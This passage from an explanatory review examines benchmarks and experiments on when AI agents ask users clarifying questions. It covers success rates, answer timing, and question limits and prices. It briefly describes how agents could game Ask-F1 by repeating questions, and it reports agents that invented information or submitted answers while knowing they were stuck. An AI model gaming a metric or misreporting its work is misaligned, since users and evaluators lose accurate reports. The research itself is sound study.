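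| GPT-5.4 | Databases | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% | 32% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Databases | 86% | 5% | 14% | 55% | 22% | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Software | 69% | 9% | 35% | 26% | 30% | 4.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Software | 85% | 5% | 36% | 48% | 41% | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | Software | 67% | 1% | 27% | 52% | 36% | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Software | 67% | 2% | 24% | 57% | 33% | 1.5 |

Opus 4.6 had the highest success rate with asking on both kinds of work, but it lost 51 points on databases and 60 on software. The paper's text gives the model's scores with asking as 38% and 12%, while its table gives 39% and 9%. Scores without asking were close to zero, so the recovered share was about 43% on databases and 14% on software.

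Success falls much faster than recall because an agent needs every answer to pass a task. Suppose a task has four blockers and an agent resolves each one 61% of the time, as Opus 4.6 did on databases. If the chances are independent, the agent resolves all four in 14% of attempts and has a 36% chance of doing so at least once in three attempts, close to the 39% of tasks Opus 4.6 passed. With 90% recall, the same calculation gives 96%, so a moderate improvement in noticing blockers could close most of the gap. The calculation is far too low for GPT-5.4, which passed 17% of the database tasks when the predicted rate was under 1%, probably because the blockers it resolved were concentrated in certain tasks.

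Noticing a gap also seems to be harder than wording a good question about it. *IdeaAMBIG* (September 2026), a benchmark of incomplete research plans, tested this on 163 real cases. GPT-5.6 Sol's clarification score was 13.6 out of 100 when it had to find the gap itself, and 80.6 when it was told what the gap was.

### How the model families fail

Trinh and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 sort more than 3,600 failed runs by cause. In these runs, GPT models mostly acted on false beliefs without noticing that anything was missing. In one run, GPT-5.4 built its query on a column called "economic_resilience", which, according to the documentation, did not exist in the database. Letting these models ask questions changed little, and they asked fewer than two per task.

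Gemini 3.1 Pro asked the most questions on databases, but nearly two-thirds of them missed, often because they were too broad. Claude Opus 4.6 explored at length, using up to five times as many tokens as the other models, but often never took the decisive step. It sometimes recognized that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) conclude in *HiL-Bench*, Scale's summary for general readers, that one model family needs to learn to detect uncertainty, another to act on it, and another to ask precisely.

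The evidence for these descriptions is uneven. According to the summary, Claude recognized that it was stuck in 45% of its "alignment failures", the runs in which it pursued the wrong goal or invented information. That figure comes from 9 of 20 database runs in which it had no way to ask, and the count was 8 of 20 when it could ask. The descriptions also fit database work better than software work, where Gemini asked less than half as many questions and hit blockers more often, and Claude had the lowest precision of the four.

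The harness also changes behaviour. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) ran HiL-Bench tasks in May with commercial coding products. With default settings, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5 passed 7%, and Claude Code running Opus 4.7 passed 3%. Some products strongly discourage questions once the agent has started writing code. The team then added a custom question tool and instructions that pressed the agents to ask. Codex's questions per attempt rose from 0.5 to 4.7 and it passed 53%, but Claude Code passed only 15%. Claude Code responded better to a rule against inferring answers from existing code than to a direct order to ask.

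### Scores in December 2026

The best current models do far better than those of April. Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, the public leaderboard, listed these scores among others on 5 December 2026:

| Model | Pass@3 with asking |
|---|---|
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 79.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 77.3% |
| Grok 4.7 | 76.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 62.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.0% |
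| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.7% |

The margin of error is 4 to 6 points, so the top three are effectively tied. The leaderboard omits the newer models' full-information scores, but no score can exceed 100%, so Muse Wonder 1.0 loses at most about 20 points by having to ask. Scale has made 200 of the tasks public and keeps the other 100 private, so some of the progress may come from training on the public ones.

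April's results are an unreliable baseline for measuring this progress. In the leaderboard's older text, Opus 4.6 is the best model, with a combined score of 24%, but the current list gives it 38%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score has risen from about 20% to 35%, while GPT-5.4's has barely changed. Scale Labs does not explain the changes.

The leaderboard's agents also get instructions that mention a knowledgeable colleague and tell them to ask for anything they can't find out. With those instructions, GPT-5.5 scores 40% and Opus 4.7 scores 42%, compared with 7% and 3% in the products with default settings. The runs may not have used exactly the same tasks, but these models probably guess without asking more often in ordinary products than the leaderboard suggests.

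*FDE-Bench*, published in October 2026, suggests that current models still overlook much of the information missing from a request. It gave vague business requests to 18 combinations of model and harness, which on average asked about 66% of the missing points. GPT-6 Astra found the most in every harness and Gemini 3.1 Pro the fewest. Combinations that found more of the missing points also delivered better work, although stronger models may simply be better at both.

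### What Ask-F1 leaves out

Ask-F1 gives a wasted question and a missed blocker the same weight. This is easier to see after rearranging the formula. If each useful question resolves a different blocker,

Ask-F1 = 2 × resolved ÷ (2 × resolved + wasted questions + missed blockers)

In the 50-question example, this gives 8 ÷ (8 + 46 + 1), or 14.5% again. If the number of blockers resolved stays the same, one more wasted question lowers the score as much as one more missed blocker.

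In practice, missed and needless questions rarely do equal harm. Suppose a task has four blockers, each question takes 3 minutes to answer, and a wrong result takes 60 minutes to fix, as in the dinner example. A reserved agent asks two questions and resolves two blockers. A talkative one asks ten and resolves all four. The reserved agent has the higher Ask-F1, 67% against 57%, but takes 66 minutes of the user's time, while the talkative one takes 30. If each question instead interrupted a developer who needed half an hour to recover, the talkative agent would be much worse.

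A standard variant called F-beta lets the evaluator choose how much weight to give missed blockers relative to wasted questions. If a missed blocker counts 20 times as much as a wasted question, the reserved agent scores 51% and the talkative one 93%. Other studies use a user-attention cost, which penalizes each question directly.

The April results show that equal weights can be misleading. On software tasks, Opus 4.6 had the lowest Ask-F1 of the four models but the highest success rate. On database tasks, its Ask-F1 was 13 points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro's, though the two resolved almost the same share of blockers. The gap was mostly due to wasted questions, of which Gemini asked about 4.2 per task and Opus 2.1. At 3 minutes each, Gemini's extra questions take up a little over 6 minutes of the user's time per task.

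As written, the formula also rewards repeated questions, because precision counts every question that addresses a blocker, even one the agent has already resolved. If the agent in the 50-question example replaced its 46 wasted questions with rephrasings of the four good ones, its precision would rise to 100% and its Ask-F1 from 14.5% to 89%, even though the rephrasings would help no one. Trinh and colleagues did deduct points for repeats when they trained a model with a reward derived from Ask-F1.

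The loophole doesn't seem to have inflated the published scores. On database tasks, Gemini asked an average of 6.6 questions per task, and 36% of them, or about 2.4, addressed a blocker. It resolved 59% of the roughly four blockers in each task, which is also about 2.4. The two numbers nearly match for every model on both kinds of work, so either the agents seldom repeated questions or the scoring software ignored repeats.

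Ask-F1 scores from different studies may not be comparable. *Interactive Prompting Assistant* (November 2026), which studies questions asked while the user is still writing the instruction, excludes "reminder" questions when calculating precision. It also reports how early each useful question comes, which Ask-F1 does not measure.

HiL-Bench's gap between full information and asking can't be used to estimate losses in ordinary work, because the benchmark kept only tasks in which guessing almost always failed. By contrast, Opus 4.5 solved 47% of the incomplete MCP-Atlas tasks without asking. If one ordinary task in ten had blockers like those in HiL-Bench and the rest had none, Opus 4.6's 51-point loss on databases would average about 5 points across all tasks. Every HiL-Bench task contains blockers, so the benchmark also can't show how often an agent would ask when nothing is missing.

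### When agents search instead of asking

DiscoBench, released in June 2026, does include steps where the agent doesn't need to ask the user anything. Tao, Deng and colleagues at Tencent and Tsinghua University wrote its 211 research questions, mostly in Chinese (*When Search Agents Should Ask*, 2026). Each is a chain of checkpoints at which the agent can search the web, ask the user or give an answer. The questions contain 463 ambiguities. A description may fit several things (38% of cases), contain a factual error (27%), or leave open which version or date the user means (24%) or which ranking applies (11%).

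One question begins with a game from a Chinese studio that "won an award", but two of the studio's games did. If the agent asks, the simulated user, played by Gemini 3 Flash, names the award. An agent that picks the wrong game will look up the wrong publisher and then the wrong game from that publisher, and nothing along the way will reveal the mistake.

When agents got no hint that questions might be ambiguous, ByteDance's Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro did best, with 43% of its final answers correct. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 41%, Claude Opus 4.7 40% and Qwen 3.6 Max 12%. On versions without the ambiguities, Gemini reached 81% and Doubao 71%, so ambiguity lowered their scores by 40 and 28 points even though they could ask for clarification. The study did not test agents that could search but not ask, so the share of the loss that asking recovered is unknown.

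Tao and colleagues then compared behaviour at 146 ambiguous checkpoints that nine of the models all reached:

| Behaviour | Average success at the checkpoint |
|---|---|
| Searched, then asked | 93.4% |
| Guessed after at most three searches | 56.5% |
| Guessed after more than three searches | 51.9% |

Depending on the model, agents guessed at between 41% and 77% of these checkpoints. The researchers argue that agents which keep searching have often noticed several candidates but don't ask which one is right. But the agents chose when to search, and they probably searched longest where the answer was hardest to find. The difference between the two kinds of guessing is also small, and it disappeared for one model and reversed for another. Guesses were rarely right even after extra searching, but that doesn't prove the searching made them worse.

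The advantage of asking was at least 29 points for every model, and it grows over consecutive checkpoints. An agent that succeeds at 56.5% of ambiguous checkpoints passes three in a row 18% of the time, while one that succeeds at 93.4% does so 81% of the time. But this comparison also has a selection problem, because an agent may be more likely to ask at checkpoints where it already understands what is unclear.

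Changing the agents' instructions gives a fairer test. Detection F1 combines precision and recall over checkpoints, much as Ask-F1 does over questions and blockers. When the researchers warned the agents about ambiguity and told them to ask when necessary, average detection F1 across ten models rose from 45% to 65%. The share of correct final answers rose only from 28.6% to 33.7%. Gemini gained 12 points, while Opus 4.7 lost one.

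Few questions were needless. Without the warning, between 79% and 95% of each model's questions addressed a real ambiguity. Qwen 3.6 Max had the highest share but asked only 0.07 questions per task, so its detection F1 was 16%. As on HiL-Bench, missed questions were the larger problem. Even after the warning, no model averaged more than 1.4 questions per task, although the tasks contained 2.2 ambiguities on average.

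Tao and colleagues also counted questions, tool calls and tokens. The warning increased Doubao's input tokens by 87% but reduced Gemini's by 2%. A useful answer can save an agent some searching, but it can also get the agent further along the chain, where it has more work to do.

On average, the warning led to half an extra question per task and 5 more correct answers per 100 tasks. That is about ten extra questions for each additional correct answer, compared with about five for Gemini. The study doesn't measure the effort of answering, but if each question took the user 3 minutes, each additional correct answer would take about 30 minutes of their time, or about 15 minutes with Gemini.

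## How does the value of an answer change as the work proceeds?

An agent can ask the right question and still get the answer too late to use it. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (May 2026), Gulati and colleagues measured how quickly answers lose their value. In their main experiment, the researchers decide in advance when the agent receives the missing information, which arrives as a user message such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." The agent can't ask any questions itself.

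The team took 84 task variants from LHAW and supplied the answer 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through the expected run. Agents also attempted each variant with full information and with no answer. The team tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash on all three LHAW benchmarks, and DeepSeek V3.2 on MCP-Atlas only. Their makers have since replaced all four models. Each model made three attempts per variant in each condition, for a total of 6,048 runs, and success again means pass@3.

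The expected run length is the average number of actions the same model took when it had full information. On MCP-Atlas this was only 6 to 20 actions, so the percentages describe very small differences. In a ten-action run, the 10% answer arrives after the first action and the 30% answer after the third. In a six-action run, both arrive after the first action because the team rounded down.

### Why an answer should lose value

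An answer can only improve work that the agent hasn't yet committed itself to. In the model behind the experiment, the share of work still open therefore sets an upper limit on what the answer is worth:

value of a late answer ≤ value at the start × (1 − share of work already committed)

Suppose knowing the goal from the start would raise success by 40 points. If the agent has already committed three-quarters of the work that depends on the goal, learning the goal now can add at most 10 points.

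One MCP-Atlas task asks for data in a format suitable for spreadsheets but doesn't specify CSV, the format the user wants. Without that detail, the agents chose JSON, a format meant for programs. Agents that were told to use CSV at 10% of the run produced it from the start. By 50%, two of the three models had begun processing the data as JSON and had to discard three to five actions. By 90%, all three had finished the task in the wrong format.

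### What the curves look like

The table gives success rates in per cent. A "pair" is one task variant attempted by one model.

| Benchmark and missing piece | Pairs | No answer | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Full information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 18 | 40 | 78 | 50 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 80 |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 28 | 33 | 46 | 36 | 36 | 32 | 25 | 57 |
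| MCP-Atlas, constraint | 23 | 12 | 17 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 12 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 21 | 46 | 86 | 81 | 67 | 81 | 71 | 83 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 24 | 63 | 100 | 92 | 79 | 79 | 75 | 83 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, constraint | 31 | 56 | 81 | 74 | 74 | 74 | 68 | 81 |
| TheAgentCompany, goal | 65 | 12 | 11 | 8 | 10 | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| TheAgentCompany, input | 50 | 19 | 23 | 21 | 25 | 21 | 21 | 29 |

The value of an answer falls most steeply for missing goals on MCP-Atlas. An answer given 10% of the way through the work recovered 38 of the 40 points lost to the missing information. At 30%, an answer recovered 10 points, and by 70% it no longer helped.

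Gulati and colleagues conclude that missing inputs, such as which file to use, keep their value until about halfway through the run. The MCP-Atlas figures hardly support this. Supplying an input 30% or 50% of the way through added 3 points, about one pair out of 28, and recovered an eighth of the loss, whereas supplying a goal at 30% recovered a quarter. The value of an input falls more slowly mainly because it was lower to begin with.

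How much value an answer loses over a run seems to depend more on the benchmark than on the kind of information. On SWE-Bench Pro, a goal supplied 90% of the way through a run still recovered 25 of 37 points. The researchers suggest that MCP-Atlas tasks usually have a single correct approach, so choosing the wrong tools in the first few actions spoils most of a short run. Code can be edited, so an agent that learns late what a function should do can often rewrite it.

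The other rows provide little evidence about timing. With full information, agents solved only 12% of the MCP-Atlas variants that lacked a constraint, so an answer could add almost nothing to the score at any point. On TheAgentCompany, they solved no such variants in any condition. The MCP-Atlas scores are surprisingly low, because three of the four models scored at least 87% there with full information when Pu and colleagues tested them. Something in the new set-up, perhaps stricter grading, probably lowered the scores.

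### Are late answers worse than none?

The paper's results contradict its summary, which states that any answer arriving after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than never asking. Including the variants with missing context, which the table above leaves out, there are 22 success rates for answers supplied at 70% or 90%. Twelve are above the rate with no answer, four equal it and six are below. All eight on SWE-Bench Pro are above, by 12 to 35 points. The paper also states that no sharp cutoff makes an answer useless.

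Late answers can harm individual runs. In one task on TheAgentCompany, the agent had to prepare a budget report and learned halfway through that all figures should be in thousands. Agents that rescaled a report they had already written sometimes introduced rounding errors, and passed fewer checkpoints than agents that were never told the rule. The table's drop from 33% to 25% for MCP-Atlas inputs supplied at 90% may be a sign of a wider effect, but the difference is about two pairs.

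Small samples limit all of these comparisons. The 18 pairs behind the steepest curve may come from as few as five different tasks. On SWE-Bench Pro, agents that received an input 10% of the way through did better than agents that had it from the start, which must be chance or an effect of the message itself. A detail may stand out more in a separate message than in a long instruction. Runs with no answer contained no such message, so some of the late gains on this benchmark may come from the separate message rather than the timing of the information.

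The pair counts are also questionable. Thirty variants and three models make 90 pairs on TheAgentCompany, but the paper reports 130. The team probably counted variants with two missing pieces under both kinds, although the paper describes assigning each variant to only one.

The latest answers to produce a statistically significant improvement over no answer came 30% of the way through the run, and only for critical variants missing a goal or a constraint. The tests covered few tasks, so later answers may still have helped.

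The paper also argues that the effect of timing depends more on the task than on the model, because the models' results rose and fell together. On TheAgentCompany, the rank correlation between models was 0.78 to 0.87, where 1 would mean an identical order. But agents failed most of these tasks no matter when they received the answer, so the correlation may simply reflect that the same tasks were hard for all the models.

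### How much work a late answer wastes

Gulati and colleagues counted an action as wasted if the agent took it before the answer arrived and the run with full information did not include it. On TheAgentCompany, the wasted share of actions rose from zero for answers at 10% of the run to 22% for answers at 90%. On MCP-Atlas it rose from 38% to 53%. The number of wasted actions grew faster than the share, because a later answer leaves more actions to which the share applies. In a ten-action run, the MCP-Atlas shares would mean about 0.4 wasted actions for an answer after the first action and almost five for an answer after the ninth. On SWE-Bench Pro, for which the team reports the number of wasted actions instead of the share, waste grew from 0.7 to 10.4 actions.

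These figures are upper limits because some of the work counted as waste is useful. For example, an agent that doesn't know which table holds the customer records may list every table in the database. That step counts as waste because an informed agent would skip it, but it helps the uninformed agent find the right table.

### When agents choose the moment themselves

In a second experiment, the same researchers gave three models a tool for asking questions and let them decide when to use it. The models each ran 100 sessions on tasks from TheAgentCompany and were warned that critical information might be missing.

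| Model | Sessions with a question | Average point of first question | Successful sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 43% of the run | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 50% of the run | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | – | not reported |

The team concludes that no model asks within the best window. For goals, this is true if the window comes from MCP-Atlas, where the useful period ended early. But these sessions took place on TheAgentCompany, where supplying a goal made no reliable difference at any point, so the experiment can't show that asking at 43% was too late. GPT-5.2's average question was in time by the team's own estimate for inputs.

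Sonnet 4.5 asked less often than GPT-5.2 and succeeded more often, but this may only mean that it was better at these tasks. How often models ask also depends on the set-up. In the tests by Pu and colleagues, the same three models asked in 87%, 79% and 32% of runs on TheAgentCompany.

### Evidence from other tasks

A larger experiment on websites supports the view that late answers still help. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, removed details from 165 web tasks, such as finding a route or editing a shop's catalogue. They recorded how an agent handled the incomplete request, replayed the run up to a chosen point, and then supplied the missing detail. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 14% of the tasks without the detail, 47% when it came 20% of the way through the run, and between 55% and 57% when it came at 40%, 60% or 80%. Sonnet 4.5 solved 13% without the detail, 47%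 when it came early, and 42% when it came at 80%.

The web agents had enough actions left after the update to adjust to it. Most of their improvement came within about ten actions of the update, whereas ten actions can be an entire run on MCP-Atlas. They also rarely had to start again. Opus 4.5 averaged 10 actions per task with the update and 11 without it. Agents that failed had often kept an old assumption. One was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user changed the starting point. It acknowledged the change but left the old address in the route form, and reported the wrong difference.

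Late information can lose value even when the agent has taken no action it would need to undo. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) inserted corrections while models, most of them small, were still reasoning about maths and programming problems. Late corrections cut accuracy by up to 60%, mainly because the models doubted the correction and went back to the original problem. Adding a short note confirming that the correction came from the user removed the loss on the two easier sets of maths problems, but not on the harder ones. An agent that has just asked a question has less reason to distrust the reply, so the experiment by Gulati and colleagues, which used unrequested messages, may understate what a requested answer would be worth at the same point.

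Newer models do much better at building software from scratch when they ask their questions first. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of working on 100 tasks based on real freelance jobs. The agent either had to finish questioning a simulated client before it wrote any code, or could alternate between asking and coding.

| Model (October 2026) | No questions | Questions before and during coding | Questions before coding only | Full information |
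|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 26% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 13% | 39% | 71% |

GPT-5.6 Luna recovered 62% of the loss when it asked questions before coding and 29% when it could mix the two. Timing explains only part of the difference, since agents in the mixed condition could have asked everything at the start. A separate test showed that these agents also understood less well what the client wanted. Li and colleagues suspect that they confused their earlier assumptions with the client's later replies.

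However, real clients can't always answer everything in advance. In the conversations behind these jobs, 69% of the requirements missing from the original request came up in the first quarter of the exchange, and the rest came up later.

### What a slow reply costs

In the forced-injection experiment, no one asks a question or waits for a reply, so the curves don't measure the person's effort or the delay. They do show what can happen to the result if an agent asks a question and keeps working from a guess until the reply arrives.

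Suppose an agent has 50 minutes of work to do. It asks about the goal after 5 minutes and gets a reply 10 minutes later. If it waits for the reply, the answer arrives with 10% of the work done, and the task is delayed by 10 minutes. If it keeps working, the answer arrives with 30% done. On MCP-Atlas, that would lower its chance of success from 78% to 50%. If a failed task takes 60 minutes to fix, as in the dinner example, the extra failures would add 0.28 × 60, or about 17 minutes on average. This is longer than the 10-minute delay, so the agent should wait.

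With the SWE-Bench Pro figures, success falls only from 86% to 81%, a loss equivalent to 3 minutes, so the agent should keep coding. The samples are too small to rely on either number, but the right choice clearly depends on how much of the work the agent can still change.

The dinner example assumed that an agent could fill the wait with other work without penalty. This holds only for steps that don't depend on the answer. In the model by Wang and colleagues, agents carry out only those steps while a question is pending. An agent that misjudges which steps depend on the answer may finish on time with the wrong result.

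## What happens to success when questions are limited or priced?

Most of the agents described so far could ask as many questions as they liked, and their success rates did not account for the user's effort in answering. Researchers have tried to restrict questions by telling the agent how busy the user is, by putting a price on each question, and by setting a hard limit. They have tested hard limits most thoroughly.

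### Telling the agent that the user is busy

Pu and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on MCP-Atlas with one of three notes about the user added to its instructions. The first described a user in a live session, waiting to answer, and told the agent not to guess. The second described a user who was working on other tasks but available. The third described a very busy user and told the agent to interrupt only to avoid a factual failure. Sonnet 4.5 attempted each of the 100 variants three times with each note. The gains below can't be compared with the pass@3 gains given earlier because they are in the average share of checkpoints passed, which was 39.3% without asking.

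| Note about the user | Questions in 300 runs | Gain from asking (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 |
| Available | 241 | 23.8 |
| No note | 186 | 23.3 |
| Very busy | 124 | 16.7 |

With the busy user, the agent asked 0.41 questions per run and gained 16.7 points, or about 40 points per question per run. With the waiting user, it asked another 0.47 questions per run and gained another 8.9 points, or only about 19 points per extra question per run.

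Suppose again that a failed task takes 60 minutes to fix, and that each checkpoint passed saves a proportional part of that time. Questions to the busy user then save about 24 minutes each, and the extra questions save about 11. Both kinds are worth asking if an answer takes 3 minutes. If a developer also needs 10–15 minutes to recover from each question, only the questions to the busy user are worth asking.

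Pu and colleagues conclude that the gain per question rises with the expected cost of the user's time. The runs without a note weaken this conclusion, because their gain per question was 0.13 points, the same as with the note saying the user was busy. Compared with no note, that note reduced the number of questions by a third and the gain by more than a quarter.

Sonnet 4.5 saved its questions for the tasks that needed them, asking 0.99 times per run on critical variants when the user was waiting and 0.22 times on benign variants when the user was busy. However, the experiment changed only the prompt. The scoring did not penalize the agent for taking up the user's time, and each note also included instructions on when to ask. The results show that Sonnet 4.5 follows instructions about asking, but not whether it can judge for itself how much an interruption would burden the user.

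### Giving the agent a price

Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, stated the cost of a question as a number in the prompt. Their assistant receives a question that may be ambiguous. It can guess what the user meant, answer several interpretations at once, or ask. Its reward is

reward = accuracy − (price per question × questions) − (price per word × words in the answer)

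Accuracy runs from 0 to 100, so at a price of 10, a clarification question is worth asking only if it raises expected accuracy by more than 10 points. The main tests used Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model from 2024. The model did not adapt when it was only told the prices, even when it first reasoned about which action would earn the highest reward. It did adapt after being trained on the conversations that had earned the highest reward at each price, including to prices that were not used in training. The tests involved short factual questions and questions about financial documents, so they don't show how a current model would respond to a price during a long task.

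In *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the agent itself estimates how much a question is worth. It lists what the user might want and how likely each possibility is, simulates the answers to a question, and estimates how much they would improve its decision. If the best available question is worth more than its price, the agent asks it. Suppose an answer would raise the chance of a correct result from 60% to 80%. The question is worth 0.2 points if a correct result is worth 1 point, and 2 points if a correct result is worth 10. At a price of 0.5 points, the agent should ask only in the second case.

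Dong and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping. Their rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. But they set the stakes in advance, making a correct diagnosis worth ten times as much as a correctly guessed animal. In ordinary use, an agent would have to estimate both how bad a mistake would be and how much the user's attention is worth.

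### Setting a hard limit

A hard limit requires no such estimates. In October 2026, a team at Columbia University and Oracle published *Ask Less, Ask Better*, the most detailed study of interruption budgets. An interruption budget caps the number of optional questions an agent may ask the user in one task. Once the agent reaches the cap, the system refuses further optional questions and tells the agent to rely on the information it has and its own judgement.

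The team counted any optional request for the user's input as an interruption, including clarification questions, requests for confirmation, and suggestions that call for a reply. Exchanges required by the company's policy, such as checking a customer's identity, did not count. A message that mixed required and optional requests counted as one interruption, however many questions it contained. A language model classified the messages, and its labels matched human labels 91% of the time, about as often as two people's labels matched each other.

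The main tests covered 382 customer-service tasks in retail, airlines, telecoms and shopping. Eight models attempted each task three times. GPT-5.5 played a reserved customer who starts with a broad request and gives details only when asked. One shopper, for example, asks for "milks & creams" without mentioning dietary requirements, package size or a maximum price.

### How the study prices a question

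The user-attention cost is a score that charges for each question, and more for questions that are hard to read or not worth asking. Here a "question" is one message to the user. GPT-5.6 Sol rates how easy each message is to read and answer, from 0 to 20, and how valuable the answer is likely to be, from 0 to 10. The cost of the message is then

cost = 1 + (1 − readability ÷ 20) + (1 − value ÷ 10)

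A question gets a high value only if the agent needs the answer, can't find it in the conversation or look it up, and can expect the user to know it. The judge sees the conversation up to the question but not the reply, so a sensible question doesn't lose points if the answer turns out to be useless.

A question rated 16 for readability and 8 for value costs 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4 units. An equally readable question about something the agent could look up would have a value of 1 and cost 2.1 units. A task's cost is the sum of the costs of its questions. Unlike Ask-F1, this sum includes no penalty for questions the agent failed to ask, which are reflected only in a lower task score (the study calls this score the reward).

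### What the limits did to success

The table gives averages over the eight models and four domains. The reward runs from 0 to 100, and the last column shows the points gained over the row above per additional unit of cost.

| Limit | Questions asked | Attention cost | Reward | Share of asking gain kept | Points per extra unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 0 | 0 | 35.4 | 0% | – |
| One | 0.84 | 1.2 | 42.3 | 49% | 5.8 |
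| Two | 1.45 | 2.1 | 45.4 | 71% | 3.3 |
| Three | 1.90 | 2.8 | 46.6 | 80% | 1.7 |
| No limit | 2.84 | 4.4 | 49.4 | 100% | 1.8 |

Compared with unlimited asking, a limit of one question cut the attention cost by 73% and lowered the reward by 7.1 points. A limit of two cut the attention cost by 52% and the reward by 4.0 points, and a limit of three cut them by 36% and 2.8 points.

Agents that asked no optional questions earned 35.4 points, or 72% of the reward with unlimited asking, so questions added the other 14 points. A limit of one question gave up 7.1 of those 14 points, keeping 49% of the benefit of asking, while a limit of three kept 80%. The study's abstract reports that agents with limits kept 86–94% of the total reward, which makes the loss look small because the total includes points earned without asking. The paper reports both sets of figures, and the 49% and 80% better show how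 a limit affects the benefit of asking.

Even the second set is measured against what these agents gained from unlimited questions, which may be far less than they could have gained. The study has no score for agents given full information, so the share of the possible gain they recovered is unknown. In the shopping tasks, agents with no question limit learned only 31% of the shopper's unstated requirements.

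These averages combine domains with very different results. With a single question, agents kept 93% of the gain from asking in shopping, where they can ask about size, colour and price in one message. They kept about a third in retail and telecoms, and about a fifth in the airline tasks, though the airline estimate is very uncertain.

Agents responded to the limits partly by changing what they asked for. Without a limit, 76% of their optional requests were clarifications, 19% were suggestions and 5% were confirmations. With a limit of one, 94% were clarifications. Clarifications fell by a little over 60%, while suggestions and confirmations almost disappeared. Some of the drop in requests therefore came from agents making fewer offers, such as an optional next step, which users may not miss much.

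The agents also asked slightly more questions per message, averaging 2.1 with a limit of one message and 1.9 without a limit. The limit still cut the number of individual questions by 68%, so the agents did not get around it by bundling.

Part of the lost reward may come from how the agents behaved after running out of questions. If an agent in the retail, airline or telecoms tasks kept trying to ask, the system eventually sent the customer a fixed message that it couldn't make further progress. With a limit of one question, this happened about 6% of the time for the three GPT models tested most closely. An agent that could carry on with a reasonable guess might lose less reward.

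### The break-even price

Whether a limit is worth its loss in reward depends on how much the user values their attention. The study combines the two in a measure of utility:

utility = reward − price × attention cost

The price is the number of reward points a user would give up to avoid one unit of cost. At the break-even price, two ways of working have equal utility:

break-even price = reward lost ÷ attention cost saved

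A limit of three loses 2.8 points and saves 4.42 − 2.84 = 1.58 units of cost, or about 1.8 points lost per unit saved. Limits of one and two lose 2.2 and 1.8 points per unit saved. A user who would give up more than about two points to avoid a unit of cost is therefore better off with a limit.

The break-even price only compares each limit with unlimited asking. To choose between limits, one can use the slope of the trade-off curve between reward and attention cost, which is in the last column of the table. At a price of 3 points, raising the limit from one to two is just worthwhile, because it earns 3.3 points per unit. Raising it to three is not worthwhile, because that earns only 1.7. At any price above 5.8, the average agent should ask nothing.

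The team chose its example price, 3 points per unit, after seeing the results. The dinner example suggests how a user might set a price. The average question in the study counts as about 1.6 units, so if it takes 3 minutes to answer, one unit is about 1.9 minutes. If a failed task takes 60 minutes to fix, one reward point is worth 0.6 minutes, and a unit is worth about 3.2 points. A limit of one or two would then be best, with almost no difference between the two. If a failure took two hours to fix, the price would halve to 1.6 points, and unlimited asking would be slightly better than any limit.

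No agent in the study saw a price for questions. The team calculated utility from finished runs, so the results show which question limit would suit a user who puts a given price on questions, but not how agents would behave if they knew that price.

### Why better askers should have a higher limit

The eight models range from GPT-6 Astra, released in 2026, to much older models such as Llama 3.3 70B. In this table, efficiency is the gain in reward compared with asking nothing, divided by the attention cost.

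| Model (October 2026 study) | Reward, no questions | Reward, limit of three | Reward, no limit | Efficiency, limit of three | Efficiency, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 51.5 | 74.3 | 74.4 | 8.9 | 7.8 |
| Grok 4.6 | 36.3 | 62.3 | 66.0 | 9.2 | 7.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 31.4 | 43.6 | 46.1 | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 40.5 | 49.5 | 53.4 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 25.0 | 26.6 | 29.1 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
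| Grok 4.3 | 42.4 | 49.2 | 57.0 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 38.0 | 44.8 | 48.9 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 17.7 | 22.2 | 20.2 | 1.9 | 0.8 |

GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.6 each gained more than twice as much per unit of cost as any of the other six models. A limit of three questions barely reduced GPT-6 Astra's success, because it seldom needed more. A limit of two reduced it by about 2 points and a limit of one by about 8. The average results for all eight models are therefore a poor guide to how a limit would affect a current agent.

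Models that ask more questions don't necessarily gain more. On the telecoms tasks with no limit on questions, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per task and gained 5.5 points, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. General ability doesn't explain the difference either. Grok 4.3 had the second-highest reward without questions but ranked sixth in efficiency.

The models that ask the best questions should be allowed the most, because each of their questions is worth more. With a penalty of 3 points per question, the best limit was three questions for GPT-6 Astra, two for Grok 4.6 and GPT-OSS-120B, and one for the other five models. However, setting a separate limit for each model raised average utility by only 0.9 points over the best single limit.

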